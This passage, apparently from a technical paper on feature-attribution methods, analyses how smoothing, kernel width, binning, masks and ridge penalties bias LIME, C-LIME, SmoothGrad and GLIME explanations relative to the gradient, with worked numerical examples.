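Because the Laplacian adds up the curvature along all d features, the bias in one feature's weight can come entirely from curvature along the others. For example, f = x₁(x₂² + … + x_d²)/2 has zero gradient at the origin, but its smoothed weight on x₁ there is (d − 1)σ²/2. With σ = 0.1, this is 0.005 for two features and 0.495 for 100. M is about 1.15 for this function for any d ≥ 2, so the bound of Mσ²d/2 is about 0.58 for 100 features, not far above the actual bias. The bias can therefore grow linearly with d, as the bound does.

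### Why a quadratic has no bias

If f is quadratic, its Hessian is constant, so M = 0 and the smoothed gradient equals the gradient at every scale, however strongly f curves. For f(t) = t² at t = 1, C-LIME and SmoothGrad both have an expected value of 2, whether σ is 0.01 or 100. The same is true of interactions such as x₁x₂. Nesterov noted that smoothing a quadratic only adds a constant to it, which doesn't change the gradient.

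So for centered noise, the bias comes from changes in curvature, not from curvature itself. A surrogate can fit a strongly curved function badly and still have the same slopes as the gradient. With σ = 3, the slopes of t² at the sampled points mostly range from about −10 to 14, and the fitted line accounts for only 18 percent of the variance in the outputs, but its expected slope is still exactly 2. A low R² therefore isn't evidence of smoothing bias.

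Changes in curvature can also cancel between features. For f = x₁³ − 3x₁x₂², the second derivatives in x₁ and x₂ are 6x₁ and −6x₁, so the Laplacian is zero everywhere and smoothing adds no bias at any σ. At (1, 1), the gradient and the smoothed gradient are both (0, −6). The cancellation requires equal noise on the two features. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on x₁ at (1, 1) changes from 0 to 3σ₁² − 3σ₂².

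Centering the perturbations on x matters just as much. The other half of Han and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers noise that multiplies the whole input by a random factor between a and 1. The explanation is then the input times the average gradient, and it tends to the input times the gradient at x as a approaches 1. All of these altered inputs lie on one side of x, so the explanation is biased even for the function t². It is (1 + a)t² instead of 2t², an error proportional to 1 − a rather than to its square.

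### A sine wave and a straight line

Let f = sin(3x₁) + x₂. At the origin its gradient is (3, 1), so x₁ matters three times as much as x₂. The partial derivative for x₁ is 3 cos(3x₁), and the average of cos(kz) over Gaussian noise is exp(−k²σ²/2), so the smoothed gradient is

(3 exp(−4.5σ²), 1).

C-LIME has the same expected slopes. The third derivative of sin(3x₁) at zero is −27, so the leading term of the bias in the first weight is −13.5σ². The second weight has no bias because f is linear in x₂.

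| σ | Exact weight on x₁ | Gradient plus leading term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.966 | 2.966 |
| 0.1 | 2.868 | 2.865 |
| 0.2 | 2.506 | 2.460 |
| 0.3 | 2.001 | 1.785 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.033 | −10.5 |

At σ = 0.1, the leading term overstates the bias by about 2 percent, and at σ = 0.2 by about 9 percent. By σ = 0.5 it gives the weight the wrong sign, and at σ = 1 it is useless. Whether σ is small enough depends on how quickly f varies. For sin(kx₁), the relative accuracy depends on kσ, so a sine that oscillates ten times faster needs a σ ten times smaller for the same accuracy.

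The exact weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal when 3 exp(−4.5σ²) = 1, at σ ≈ 0.49. Above this, both methods rank x₂ first, while the gradient ranks x₁ first. At σ = 1, the samples cover several rises and falls of the sine, so the uphill and downhill slopes nearly cancel. The small weight on x₁ accurately describes the lack of an overall trend in x₁ across this neighborhood, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of a small change at the origin.

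Since the weights converge, their ranking must match the gradient's once σ is small enough, provided no two entries of the gradient are equal in size. If two entries are tied, the rankings may never match. For f = sin(x₁) + x₂, the gradient at the origin is (1, 1), but the smoothed gradient is (exp(−σ²/2), 1), so both methods rank x₂ first in expectation at every σ above zero. Comparing rankings would therefore show a disagreement even at σ = 0.001, where the weights differ by less than one part in a million.

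The leading term is the start of a longer series. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded SmoothGrad into the gradient plus terms with even powers of σ and ever higher derivatives. They concluded that SmoothGrad doesn't make the gradient smooth, because no term in the series corresponds to smoothing. But the smoothing comes from the series as a whole. For the sine, it is

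3(1 − 4.5σ² + 10.125σ⁴ − …),

which adds up to 3 exp(−4.5σ²). This is the slope of the sine multiplied by a factor that shrinks rapid oscillations the most, which is what smoothing normally means.

### The same bias in derivative-free optimization

Researchers in derivative-free optimization minimize functions they can evaluate but not differentiate. Many of their methods estimate the gradient of the blurred function F from outputs at Gaussian perturbations, so the researchers have had to bound the same bias.

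Nesterov proved bounds of (σ/2)L(d + 3)^(3/2) for an L-Lipschitz gradient and (σ²/6)M(d + 4)² for an M-Lipschitz Hessian. These have the right powers of σ but grow too quickly with the number of features, d. With 100 features, the second bound is about 1,800Mσ², compared with 50Mσ² from the argument above. Nesterov's is larger because he bounds the error in the outputs and multiplies it by the length of the displacement before averaging, which brings in the fourth power of the length instead of the square.

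Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked with differences between gradients instead and got Lσ√d and Mσ²d. Their second bound is twice as large as necessary because they compare the Hessians at two unknown points on opposite sides of x and allow for the greatest possible distance between them. *GRZO* (2026), which fine-tunes language models without backpropagation, gives the sharper bound Mσ²d/2. The same mathematics applies there, although d is very large because the gradient is taken with respect to the model's parameters.

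For f = sin(3x₁) + x₂, L = 9 and M = 27. At σ = 0.1, the actual bias is 0.13. The sharper Hessian bound is 0.27, Berahas and colleagues' bound is 0.54, and Nesterov's is 1.62. The bound Lσ√d is 1.27 because it doesn't use the cancellation of Hz. At σ = 1, however, Lσ√d is 12.7, while the sharper Hessian bound is 27. Neither bound is very useful at that scale, because the weight on x₁ only falls from 3 to 0.03.

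Berahas and colleagues also analyzed central differences, which change one feature at a time by σ in both directions and divide the change in f by 2σ. If the Hessian is M-Lipschitz, the bias is at most Mσ²√d/6. With 100 features, this bound is 30 times smaller than the smoothed gradient's bound of Mσ²d/2, because each query is only σ from x, while a typical Gaussian draw is 10σ away. Even with one feature, the leading bias term for central differences is (σ²/6)f‴, a third of the smoothed gradient's (σ²/2)f‴.

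Berahas and colleagues found in their experiments that finite differences approximated the gradient much more efficiently than Gaussian smoothing. So if a model is smooth and noise-free but users can only query its outputs, central differences may be a better way to get its gradient than C-LIME. Central differences take two queries per feature, or 200 for 100 features. C-LIME makes more sense if the user wants the average slope over a neighborhood.

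### Slope bias in local linear regression

Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the slope of an unknown curve g from noisy data. In local linear regression, they fit a line to the data points near x, with weights that fall off over a distance h, the bandwidth. Chang and Braun (2026), in *Bias Reduction for Local Polynomial Derivative Estimation*, give the expected slope for a Gaussian kernel as

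g′ + (h²/2) g‴ + (h⁴/8) g⁽⁵⁾ + …

This is the one-feature series for the smoothed gradient, with h in place of σ. The two match because the formula treats the data as evenly spread around x, so the Gaussian kernel weights the points in the same proportions as C-LIME's Gaussian sampling.

Chang and Braun also treat other symmetric kernels. The leading bias term is still proportional to h²g‴, so all of these fits converge to the gradient at the same rate, but the size of the term depends on the kernel. At equal standard deviation, the leading bias of a uniform kernel is 60 percent of the Gaussian's. For the cubic at 0, for example, the surrogate slope is 1.8σ² with uniform noise and 3σ² with Gaussian noise. For the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola cut off at zero that is common in statistics, the ratio is about 71 percent.

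Knowing the rate lets us correct for the bias. Chang and Braun adapt a method from earlier work on estimating g itself. They fit the slope at several bandwidths, plot the results against h² and extrapolate to h² = 0. For C-LIME with two scales, σ and 2σ, the extrapolated slope is four thirds of the slope at σ minus one third of the slope at 2σ. For the sine, the expected slopes are 2.868 at 0.1 and 2.506 at 0.2, so the extrapolated slope is 2.989, which reduces the bias from 0.132 to 0.011.

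Their own method, data sharpening, uses a single bandwidth. It replaces g with 2g minus the blurred g before fitting the line. With a Gaussian kernel, this removes the h² term from the bias and leaves a bias of order h⁴. On the sine at σ = 0.1, it would give a slope of 2.994. In their simulations, sharpening reduced the bias but could increase the variance.

Corrections like these could help when a model's outputs are too noisy to use a very small σ, but they work only at scales where the leading term is accurate. Extrapolating from the sine's slopes at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 gives 1.29, far from the true value of 3.

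## What a shrinking kernel width does in the different versions of LIME

C-LIME's slopes tend to the gradient of a smooth model as its samples move closer to x. LIME keeps its samples fixed and shrinks the kernel width ν, and its limit depends on the inputs to the linear fit and the distance used in the weights. With unlimited samples and no penalty on the coefficients, there are four cases.

| Inputs to the fit | Weights fall with | Limit of the coefficient for feature j |
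|---|---|---|
| Raw feature values | distance from x | partial derivative of f at x |
| On/off masks | number of features removed | drop in f when feature j alone is removed |
| Same-bin indicators | distance from x | drop in f when feature j moves to the nearest edge of its bin |
| Same-bin indicators | number of features in a different bin | average drop in f when feature j moves to another bin |

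Only the first limit is a derivative. The others are changes in f over a finite step, and a narrower kernel doesn't shorten the step.

### Raw features and samples centered elsewhere

Suppose the samples come from a Gaussian with center μ and standard deviation s, and a sample at a gets the weight exp(−‖a − x‖²/(2ν²)). With many samples, weighting them has the same effect as drawing them from a density proportional to the Gaussian times the weight. The product of two Gaussian curves is another Gaussian curve, and completing the square gives its center and variance:

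m = (ν²μ + s²x)/(ν² + s²), τ² = ν²s²/(ν² + s²).

Garreau and von Luxburg base their first analysis of LIME on this merged Gaussian. (Their main text prints the second formula as a standard deviation, but their proof shows that it is the variance.)

A kernel-weighted fit on raw features is therefore C-LIME with center m and scale τ. Its large-sample slopes are the average gradient around m. As ν goes to zero with s fixed, m tends to x and τ tends to zero, so these slopes tend to the gradient at x if the gradient is continuous there.

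For small ν, the center m differs from x by about ν²(μ − x)/s², and τ² is about ν². Expanding the average gradient around x gives

slopes = ∇f(x) + ν² [H(μ − x)/s² + ½∇(Δf)(x)] + terms smaller than ν².

The second term in the brackets is the smoothing bias of a centered neighborhood. The first term is new and arises because more of the samples near x lie on the side facing μ. It depends on curvature rather than on changes in curvature, so a quadratic model is biased here even though it has no bias under centered sampling. The series for local linear regression lacked this term because it was derived for evenly spread data. If the sampling density p isn't Gaussian, the gradient of log p at x replaces (μ − x)/s².

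For f(t) = (t − 1)², the gradient at x = 2 is 2. Sampling centered at x gives a slope of exactly 2 at every scale. If the samples instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope is 2(m − 1) = 2(1 − ν²)/(1 + ν²), where ν is the kernel width and m is the kernel-weighted mean of the samples.

| Kernel width ν | Center m of the merged Gaussian | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
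| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 |

The slope of the fit converges to the gradient as the kernel width shrinks, but it has the wrong sign for any width above 1, because the merged Gaussian is then centered on the other side of the parabola's minimum.

The LIME library's defaults are well into this range. With binning off, the library samples around the training mean. In units of each feature's training standard deviation, s = 1 and ν = 0.75√d, so the center m lies a fraction 1/(1 + 0.5625d) of the way from the training mean to x. That fraction is 64 percent for one feature, 13 percent for 12 and under 2 percent for 100. If the parabola above describes one feature in a table of 12, the default width gives that feature a slope of −1.48 instead of 2, even if the other 11 features have no effect on f.

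A coefficient with the wrong sign does more harm than one with the wrong size, because people read the direction first. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) note in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that researchers commonly interpret LIME coefficients as approximate local marginal effects. Of the 181 papers they reviewed that used LIME or the Shapley-based method SHAP, about 42.5 percent went further and treated the explanations as evidence about the data. The library's option to center the samples on x removes the H(μ − x)/s² term and would restore the slope of 2 in this example.

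### With masks, the limit is leave-one-out

For text and images, LIME's linear model takes masks as input, which are strings of ones and zeros that mark each feature as kept or removed. Let g(z) be the explained model's output when each feature removed by mask z is replaced with a reference value, such as a gray patch. Even the masks nearest to the original input remove an entire feature, so they can't be arbitrarily close to it.

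The simplest case is the one where all masks are equally likely and the weight falls by the same factor w = exp(−1/(2ν²)) for each feature removed. Weighting the masks then has the same effect as keeping each feature independently with probability q = 1/(1 + w). For independent features, the least-squares covariance formula reduces to

coefficient of feature j = E[g | j kept] − E[g | j removed].

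Whether or not f is smooth, LIME's coefficient for feature j at every kernel width is the average drop in the output from removing j while every other feature stays with probability q. With a very wide kernel, q is 1/2, and the coefficient is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. As the width ν goes to zero, q tends to 1, so all the other features stay and the coefficient becomes the leave-one-out value, f(x) minus the output without feature j.

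The library's usual kernel for masks is harder to analyze because its weights don't fall by a constant factor with each feature removed. It uses the cosine distance, which equals 1 minus the square root of the share of features kept. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, argued that the limit is still leave-one-out and confirmed it numerically. They said they didn't prove it because LIME's coefficients at a given width are hard to derive, but a proof doesn't need those coefficients.

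Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of masks with one and two features removed. Fitting the full mask and the d single removals exactly gives d + 1 equations in the d coefficients and the intercept, and the leave-one-out values solve them. This solution's errors on the remaining masks don't depend on the kernel width, and none of those masks has a weight above w₂, so the solution's total weighted loss is at most Cw₂ for some constant C. The best fit's loss can't be larger, so its squared error on any single removal is at most Cw₂/w₁. This bound goes to zero as the kernel narrows because w₂ shrinks much faster than w₁. In the limit, the best fit must satisfy all d + 1 equations, whose only solution is the leave-one-out values.

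Leave-one-out can miss features that a model uses. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, consider a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If a review contains all three words, removing any one of them doesn't change the output, so a narrow kernel gives all three a coefficient of zero. By the formula above, the coefficient is 1 − q² for "food" and q(1 − q) for each of the other two words. With a very wide kernel, these are 0.75 and 0.25. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME at its default width on a review with 35 distinct words, the words that decided the prediction received high coefficients.

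For a smooth f, the leave-one-out value for feature j is the distance between x and the reference value along that feature, times the average partial derivative over that distance. With f(t) = t³, x = 1 and a reference of 0, the leave-one-out value is 1, while the gradient at x is 3. We can recover the gradient only by moving the reference toward x and dividing the leave-one-out value by the distance. A reference of 0.9 gives 0.271/0.1 = 2.71, and a reference of 0.99 gives 2.97.

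LIME is usually far from the leave-one-out limit. With cosine distance and 10 features, the squared width in Lin and colleagues' kernel would have to shrink to about 0.0018 for a sample with two features removed to weigh 1 percent as much as a sample with one removed. They give the default for images as 0.25. For 10 to 25 features, they found that LIME at its default widths almost matches the Banzhaf value.

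Their conclusion is less secure for text, because they treat the library's default of 25 as the actual kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the library first multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the true width is 0.25. At that width, a document that has lost half its words gets a weight of about 0.5, and one that has lost 90 percent gets about 0.02. Text LIME also draws the number of deleted words uniformly, so some masks are more likely than others. When Mardaoui and Garreau plotted one word's coefficient against the width, the coefficient was negative at widths near 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

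### Binned features and the nearest edge

In their first paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analyze a version of tabular LIME with same-bin indicators, Gaussian samples, bins at the Gaussian's quartiles and weights that fall with the ordinary distance from x. For a linear f with slope aⱼ on feature j, they prove that with many samples the coefficient approaches

−aⱼθⱼ/(αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)).

Here αⱼ is the probability that the merged Gaussian assigns to the bin that contains xⱼ, and θⱼ is τ² times the difference between the merged density at the bin's upper edge and at its lower edge. Under the merged Gaussian, feature j has mean mⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ inside the bin and mⱼ + θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) outside it. The coefficient is therefore the slope times the difference between these means, inside minus outside.

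Their example is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ in a table with ten features. With ν = 1, the coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1. They differ in size, although the two slopes do not, because the inside and outside means differ by 1.14 for the first feature and by 0.41 for the second. With ν = 0.53, the second feature disappears from the explanation while the first keeps a nonzero coefficient.

The second feature disappears because the merged Gaussian is then centered on the midpoint of the feature's bin, which makes the inside and outside means equal. The center moves from μ toward x as the kernel narrows, so this happens at some width whenever the midpoint lies between μⱼ and xⱼ. At widths below 0.53, the center has passed the midpoint, so the formula gives the second feature a positive coefficient even though its slope is −10. Garreau and von Luxburg don't mention this.

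We can take the limit from the same formula. As ν goes to zero, the merged Gaussian concentrates at x, so the mean inside the bin tends to xⱼ. The little weight that remains outside lies just beyond the nearest edge eⱼ, so the mean outside tends to eⱼ. The coefficient therefore tends to

aⱼ(xⱼ − eⱼ).

The coefficient has the same sign as the slope if the nearest bin edge is below xⱼ, and the opposite sign if it is above. For example, suppose a feature has slope 10 and value 0.5, and its training distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its bin runs from 0 to 0.674, so the nearest edge is above it and the coefficient is negative.

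| Kernel width ν | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| very large | 4.33 |
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.14 |
| 0.2 | −3.15 |
| 0.1 | −2.27 |
| 0.05 | −1.88 |
| limit at 0 | −1.74 |

The negative limit is correct as a comparison between samples inside and outside the bin. Near x, the samples outside the bin are those just above 0.674, where f is higher than at x. But a user who reads "this feature lies between 0 and 0.674, which lowers the prediction" would probably conclude that raising the feature from 0.4 to 0.5 also lowers the prediction, which is false.

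The formula for masks extends this to nonlinear models. Under the merged Gaussian the features are independent, so the coefficient is the average output with feature j inside its bin minus the average with it outside. For a continuous f that doesn't grow too fast, this difference tends to f(x) minus the output with feature j moved to its nearest edge. This is a leave-one-out value with the edge as the reference. If we divide it by the distance to the edge, thinner bins would bring it closer to a derivative.

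This limit assumes that the number of samples goes to infinity before the width goes to zero. In the example, only 0.02 percent of the total weight lies outside the bin at ν = 0.05, and a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁸ at ν = 0.02. With a fixed number of samples, once the width is small enough, every sample with noticeable weight shares all its bins with x. The indicators are then all ones, and, as Garreau and von Luxburg remark, the fit is a constant. The other samples still have positive weights, which would determine the coefficients in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding or a small penalty is enough to erase their effect.

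### Why the second paper reports coefficients of zero

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg state that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel narrows. This is compatible with the limit at the nearest edge because this paper uses the library's default weights, which depend only on how many features fall in a different bin from x. A sample just across an edge therefore gets no more weight than one at the far end of the next bin.

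The limit for these weights isn't zero either. They fall by a constant factor for each mismatched feature, so the formula for masks applies again. As ν goes to zero, the coefficient tends to the average of f with every feature in the same bin as x, minus its average with feature j redrawn from the other bins. For a linear f, the coefficient at every width is the slope times the difference between the mean of the feature's own bin and the average of the other bins' means. For the feature in the table, this is 4.33 whether ν is 0.01 or 100, if the samples in each bin follow the training Gaussian. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this result for linear models and remark that the size of the explanation doesn't depend on the width. This contradicts their general statement that the coefficients vanish.

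The general statement appears to overlook a denominator in their formula for the coefficients. The terms that tend to zero are divided by a quantity that tends to zero at the same rate, so the ratio can stay finite. Their plots also show coefficients shrinking to zero at narrow widths, but they ran the experiments with the library's default ridge penalty, which they note begins to matter when the weights are small. The zeros in the plots are therefore an effect of the penalty, not of the kernel alone.

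For narrow kernels, ordinary distance and the library's distance can give values with opposite signs, −1.74 and 4.33 in this example. In the first paper, Garreau and von Luxburg describe ordinary distance as a smoothed version of the library's distance with the same behavior, which is roughly true for wide kernels.

Counting bins can also give a coefficient near zero to a feature the model uses, depending on the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an input x near the middle. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins per feature but all close to zero with five, because x then lay in the central bin of each feature, whose mean equals the average of the other bins' means. Counting bins also gives every input in the same box of bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Since the gradient usually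 varies within a box, no choice of ν can make this version recover it.

### The ridge penalty

A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared slopes to the loss. If the loss is an average over samples with variance σ² on every feature, the penalized slopes are the unpenalized ones multiplied by

σ²/(σ² + λ).

With λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.99 at σ = 1, 0.5 at σ = 0.1 and 0.01 at σ = 0.01. For any fixed λ above zero, the slopes tend to zero as the neighborhood shrinks, however steep f is. They tend to the gradient only if λ shrinks faster than σ². The factor is the same for every feature, so the penalty preserves the signs and ranking of the large-sample slopes, and a user who looks only at the order of the features may not notice the shrinkage.

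The library applies its default penalty of 1 to a sum over the samples instead of an average, so the λ in the formula is 1 divided by the total weight of the samples. With 5,000 samples of weight 1, λ is 0.0002, and the slopes shrink by 2 percent at σ = 0.1 and by two thirds at σ = 0.01. Mardaoui and Garreau ignore the penalty in their theory because 5,000 samples far outnumber the few dozen distinct words in a typical document. But a narrow kernel reduces the total weight, which makes the same penalty much stronger.

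### How many samples still count

If the samples are centered on x, their average weight is (ν²/(ν² + s²))^(d/2). With ten features and a kernel a tenth as wide as the sampling distribution, this is about 10⁻¹⁰, so 5,000 samples have a total weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. For features measured in units of s, the default penalty multiplies the slopes by about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the explanation is effectively zero.

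Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because almost no samples contribute to the fit. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Averaging the Gaussian weights and their squares gives the effective share of a large sample:

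[ν²(ν² + 2s²)/(ν² + s²)²]^(d/2).

For ν/s = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.0197.

| Features d | Effective share of the samples | Share × 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 702 |
| 2 | 2% | 99 |
| 3 | 0.28% | 14 |
| 5 | 0.0055% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 3 in a billion | 0.000015 |

A value below 1 in the last column means that 5,000 samples are too few for the formula to apply. In an actual run, the one or two samples nearest to x would take almost all the weight. With ten features, we would need to query f more than 300 billion times to get the equivalent of 1,000 equally weighted samples.

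Sampling around μ instead of x reduces the share further, by a factor of about 140 if x lies √10 standard deviations from μ, a typical distance for a training example with ten features.

The default width is large enough to avoid the problem. With ten features it is about 2.4 standard deviations, and a sample centered on the instance keeps an effective size of 89 percent of the points drawn. But at that width the kernel does little to make the fit local. Unless the table has only a few features, a user who narrows the kernel to get closer to the gradient will run out of useful samples long before the bias becomes small.

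The same problem arises with masks. Tan and colleagues point out that with 20 features, only about 2 in 100,000 random masks remove at most one feature. A run with 5,000 random masks would usually contain no single removals, although the leave-one-out limit depends entirely on them. Computing the leave-one-out values exactly takes 21 queries.

### Sampling locally instead of weighting

Tan and colleagues move the weights into the sampling. Their framework, GLIME, draws samples from the density proportional to the original density times the weight, so every sample counts equally. For masks, GLIME-Binomial keeps each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is their kernel width. GLIME-Binomial has the same large-sample limit as LIME with their weights if the penalty's effect vanishes as the sample grows. For continuous inputs, GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to x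 and uses no weights, as C-LIME does.

The GLIME paper compares the methods on 100 ImageNet images using ResNet18. Its stability measure is the overlap between the sets of 20 highest-ranked patches when each method is run with ten random seeds, where 1 means identical sets. At a width of 0.25, LIME's overlap was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while both GLIME versions were stable with 200 to 400. LIME's linear fit also had an R² close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, as would happen if the penalty dominated the fit.

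Removing the weights made LIME considerably more stable at narrow widths, while removing only the penalty helped a little. This suggests that the lack of useful samples was the larger problem, as expected from the effective sample sizes above.

The effect of a kernel width of 0.25 depends on the distance function. Lin and colleagues analyzed LIME with cosine distance and found its default close to the wide-kernel limit. Tan and colleagues set the library to Euclidean distance, which they say is the recommended choice for images. With 20 patches, a mask that removes half of them gets a weight of about 0.7 under cosine distance and about 10⁻⁷⁰ under Euclidean distance. The instability that Tan and colleagues measured at 0.25 therefore isn't evidence about LIME with cosine distance. Anyone who reports a kernel width should also report the distance function.

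GLIME-Binomial appeared stable at this width, with an overlap of 0.952 with 128 samples and 0.998 with 1,024. But by the paper's formula, it removes each patch with a probability of only about one in nine million. With 40 patches and 1,024 samples, fewer than one run in 200 would remove even a single patch. If the experiment followed that formula, nearly all the runs agreed because they used only copies of the original image. At a width of 0.5, where removals do occur, the overlap with 128 samples was 0.596.

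The results for GLIME-Gauss are more convincing, because its samples always differ from x. At a width of 0.25, its overlap was 0.872 with 128 samples and 0.911 with 1,024. ALIME, which weights samples by their distance in an autoencoder's internal representation, had overlaps of 0.618 and 0.803 at those sample sizes.

Ten participants also rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's on average. For correct predictions, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanations matched their own understanding, and the averages were 3.37 for GLIME and 2.96 for LIME. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and the averages were 3.42 and 2.33. These ratings measure whether an explanation looks sensible to people, which doesn't establish that it is close to the gradient or any other target.

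Tan and colleagues also claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. They base this on upper bounds on how many samples suffice, which grow with d⁹2^(8d)exp(8/σ²) for LIME and with d⁵exp(4/σ²) for GLIME-Binomial. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that LIME needs more samples. Such bounds can also be extremely loose. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound for text LIME grows with exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width, yet their large-sample formulas matched experiments with 5,000 samples well.

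For raw features, the case for local sampling doesn't depend on these bounds. If we draw 5,000 samples from a Gaussian centered on x with σ = 0.1, they all have equal weight, however many features there are. The library's default penalty then leaves 98 percent of each slope, whereas it leaves five billionths in the kernel-weighted fit with ten features.

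## How perturbation scale and curvature set the size of disagreement

With a smooth f and many Gaussian samples, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and a kernel-weighted fit on raw features each return the average gradient over some neighborhood. The plain gradient is the average over a neighborhood that contains only x. Two of these explanations can therefore differ only if their neighborhoods differ and the gradient changes between them. We can use the curvature of f and the positions of the two neighborhoods to work out how much disagreement to expect.

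### Moving one neighborhood onto the other

Let u be a random input from one neighborhood and v a random input from the other. The explanations are E[∇f(u)] and E[∇f(v)]. We may pair the inputs however we like, as long as u and v each keep their own distribution. For any pairing,

‖E[∇f(u)] − E[∇f(v)]‖ ≤ E‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L E‖u − v‖.

Here L is the largest curvature, the most that H stretches a unit vector at any input between a paired u and v. The first inequality holds because the length of an average of vectors is never more than the average of their lengths. The second comes from adding up the gradient's changes along the straight line from v to u.

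The left-hand side doesn't depend on the pairing, so we can choose the pairing with the smallest average distance. This smallest average is the Wasserstein distance between the two neighborhoods, which is how far, on average, we would have to move the inputs of one to turn it into the other. So the disagreement is at most the largest curvature times the Wasserstein distance.

| One neighborhood | The other neighborhood | Average distance |
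|---|---|---|
| only x | Gaussian around x with scale σ | at most σ√d |
| Gaussian around x with scale σ₁ | Gaussian around x with scale σ₂ | at most \|σ₁ − σ₂\|√d |
| Gaussian around m₁ | the same Gaussian around m₂ | ‖m₁ − m₂‖ |
| only x | the straight segment from a reference r to x | ‖x − r‖/2 |

We can't improve the bound without knowing more about f. For f(t) = (L/2) t|t|, the slope is L|t|, and its averages around 0 at scales σ₁ and σ₂ differ by 0.80L|σ₁ − σ₂|. The average distance between these two neighborhoods is 0.80|σ₁ − σ₂|, so the disagreement equals the bound.

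The bound also limits changes in feature ranking. If the bound is D, each feature's weight differs by at most D between the two explanations, so two features whose weights differ in magnitude by more than 2D in one explanation must have the same order in the other.

### Differences in center and differences in spread

To find the disagreement itself when the neighborhoods are small, let one have center m₁ and scale σ₁ and the other have center m₂ and scale σ₂. Let c be the midpoint between the centers, and expand the gradient around c:

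∇f(c + w) = ∇f(c) + Hw + second-order terms in w.

The average of w is (m₁ − m₂)/2 in one neighborhood and −(m₁ − m₂)/2 in the other, so subtracting the averages of Hw leaves H(m₁ − m₂). The second-order terms depend on the averages of the products wⱼwₖ. Each of these is a covariance plus a product of offsets from c. The offsets in the two neighborhoods are equal and opposite, so their products are the same and cancel, which leaves only the covariances. The result is

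disagreement = H(m₁ − m₂) + ½(σ₁² − σ₂²) ∇(Δf) + smaller terms,

with all derivatives taken at c. For correlated noise with covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, half the sum of the diagonal entries of (Σ₁ − Σ₂)H replaces ½(σ₁² − σ₂²)Δf, again with Σ₁ and Σ₂ held fixed when we take the gradient.

Suppose one method samples the cubic t³ around 1 with scale 0.1 and another samples it around 0.9 with scale 0.2. Their expected slopes are 3.03 and 2.55. The second derivative H is 5.7 at the midpoint, 0.95, so the difference in centers contributes 5.7 × 0.1 = 0.57. The difference in spreads contributes 3(0.01 − 0.04) = −0.09. These contributions sum to 0.48, the difference between the two slopes.

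The two contributions can also cancel. If the method centered at 0.9 used a scale of about 0.45, its slope would also be 3.03. Two explanations can therefore match at one input even though they describe different regions.

The upper bound on disagreement is proportional to L, so it rises with curvature. The disagreement itself scales with curvature only if the neighborhoods have different centers. If f is quadratic, the disagreement is exactly H(m₁ − m₂), so multiplying H by ten multiplies the disagreement by ten. If the centers coincide, this term is zero, and only changes in curvature can cause disagreement.

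At t = 0, the parabola 50t² has a curvature of 100 but no smoothing bias. The curvature of sin(3t) is zero at the same point, yet its bias is 0.13 at σ = 0.1. This is consistent with the bound because L is the largest curvature anywhere in the neighborhood, which is 9 for the sine.

When two neighborhoods have different centers, the difference between their average gradients depends partly on the direction of the shift. The function 50(x₁ − x₂)² is steeply curved, but it doesn't change when both features increase by the same amount, so moving a neighborhood by (0.1, 0.1) leaves its average gradient unchanged. Moving it by (0.1, −0.1) changes the average gradient by (20, −20).

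Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to mathematical choices such as the reference and the perturbation distribution. For methods that average gradients, those choices determine m₁ − m₂ and σ₁² − σ₂². The model matters equally, because these differences have an effect only when multiplied by derivatives of f. On a linear model, every choice of neighborhood gives the same weights.

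### A quadratic whose ranking flips

Take f = x₁ + (k/2)x₁² + 0.5x₂ at the origin, with k > 0. The gradient is (1, 0.5), so x₁ ranks first. Now lower one feature at a time by a step t, record the drop in f and divide it by t. For x₁ this gives

(f(0, 0) − f(−t, 0))/t = (t − kt²/2)/t = 1 − kt/2,

and for x₂ it gives 0.5. The weights are therefore (1 − kt/2, 0.5). They tie at t = 1/k, and just above that step x₂ ranks first.

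With centered Gaussian noise, C-LIME and SmoothGrad average the partial derivative 1 + kz₁. Because z₁ has mean zero, their expected weights are (1, 0.5) at every scale and for every k. The table shows the case k = 10.

| Step t, or scale σ | Weights from a downward step | Ranked first by size | Weights from centered Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.95, 0.5) | x₁ | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.05 | (0.75, 0.5) | x₁ | (1, 0.5) |
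| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | tie | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.2 | (0, 0.5) | x₂ | (1, 0.5) |
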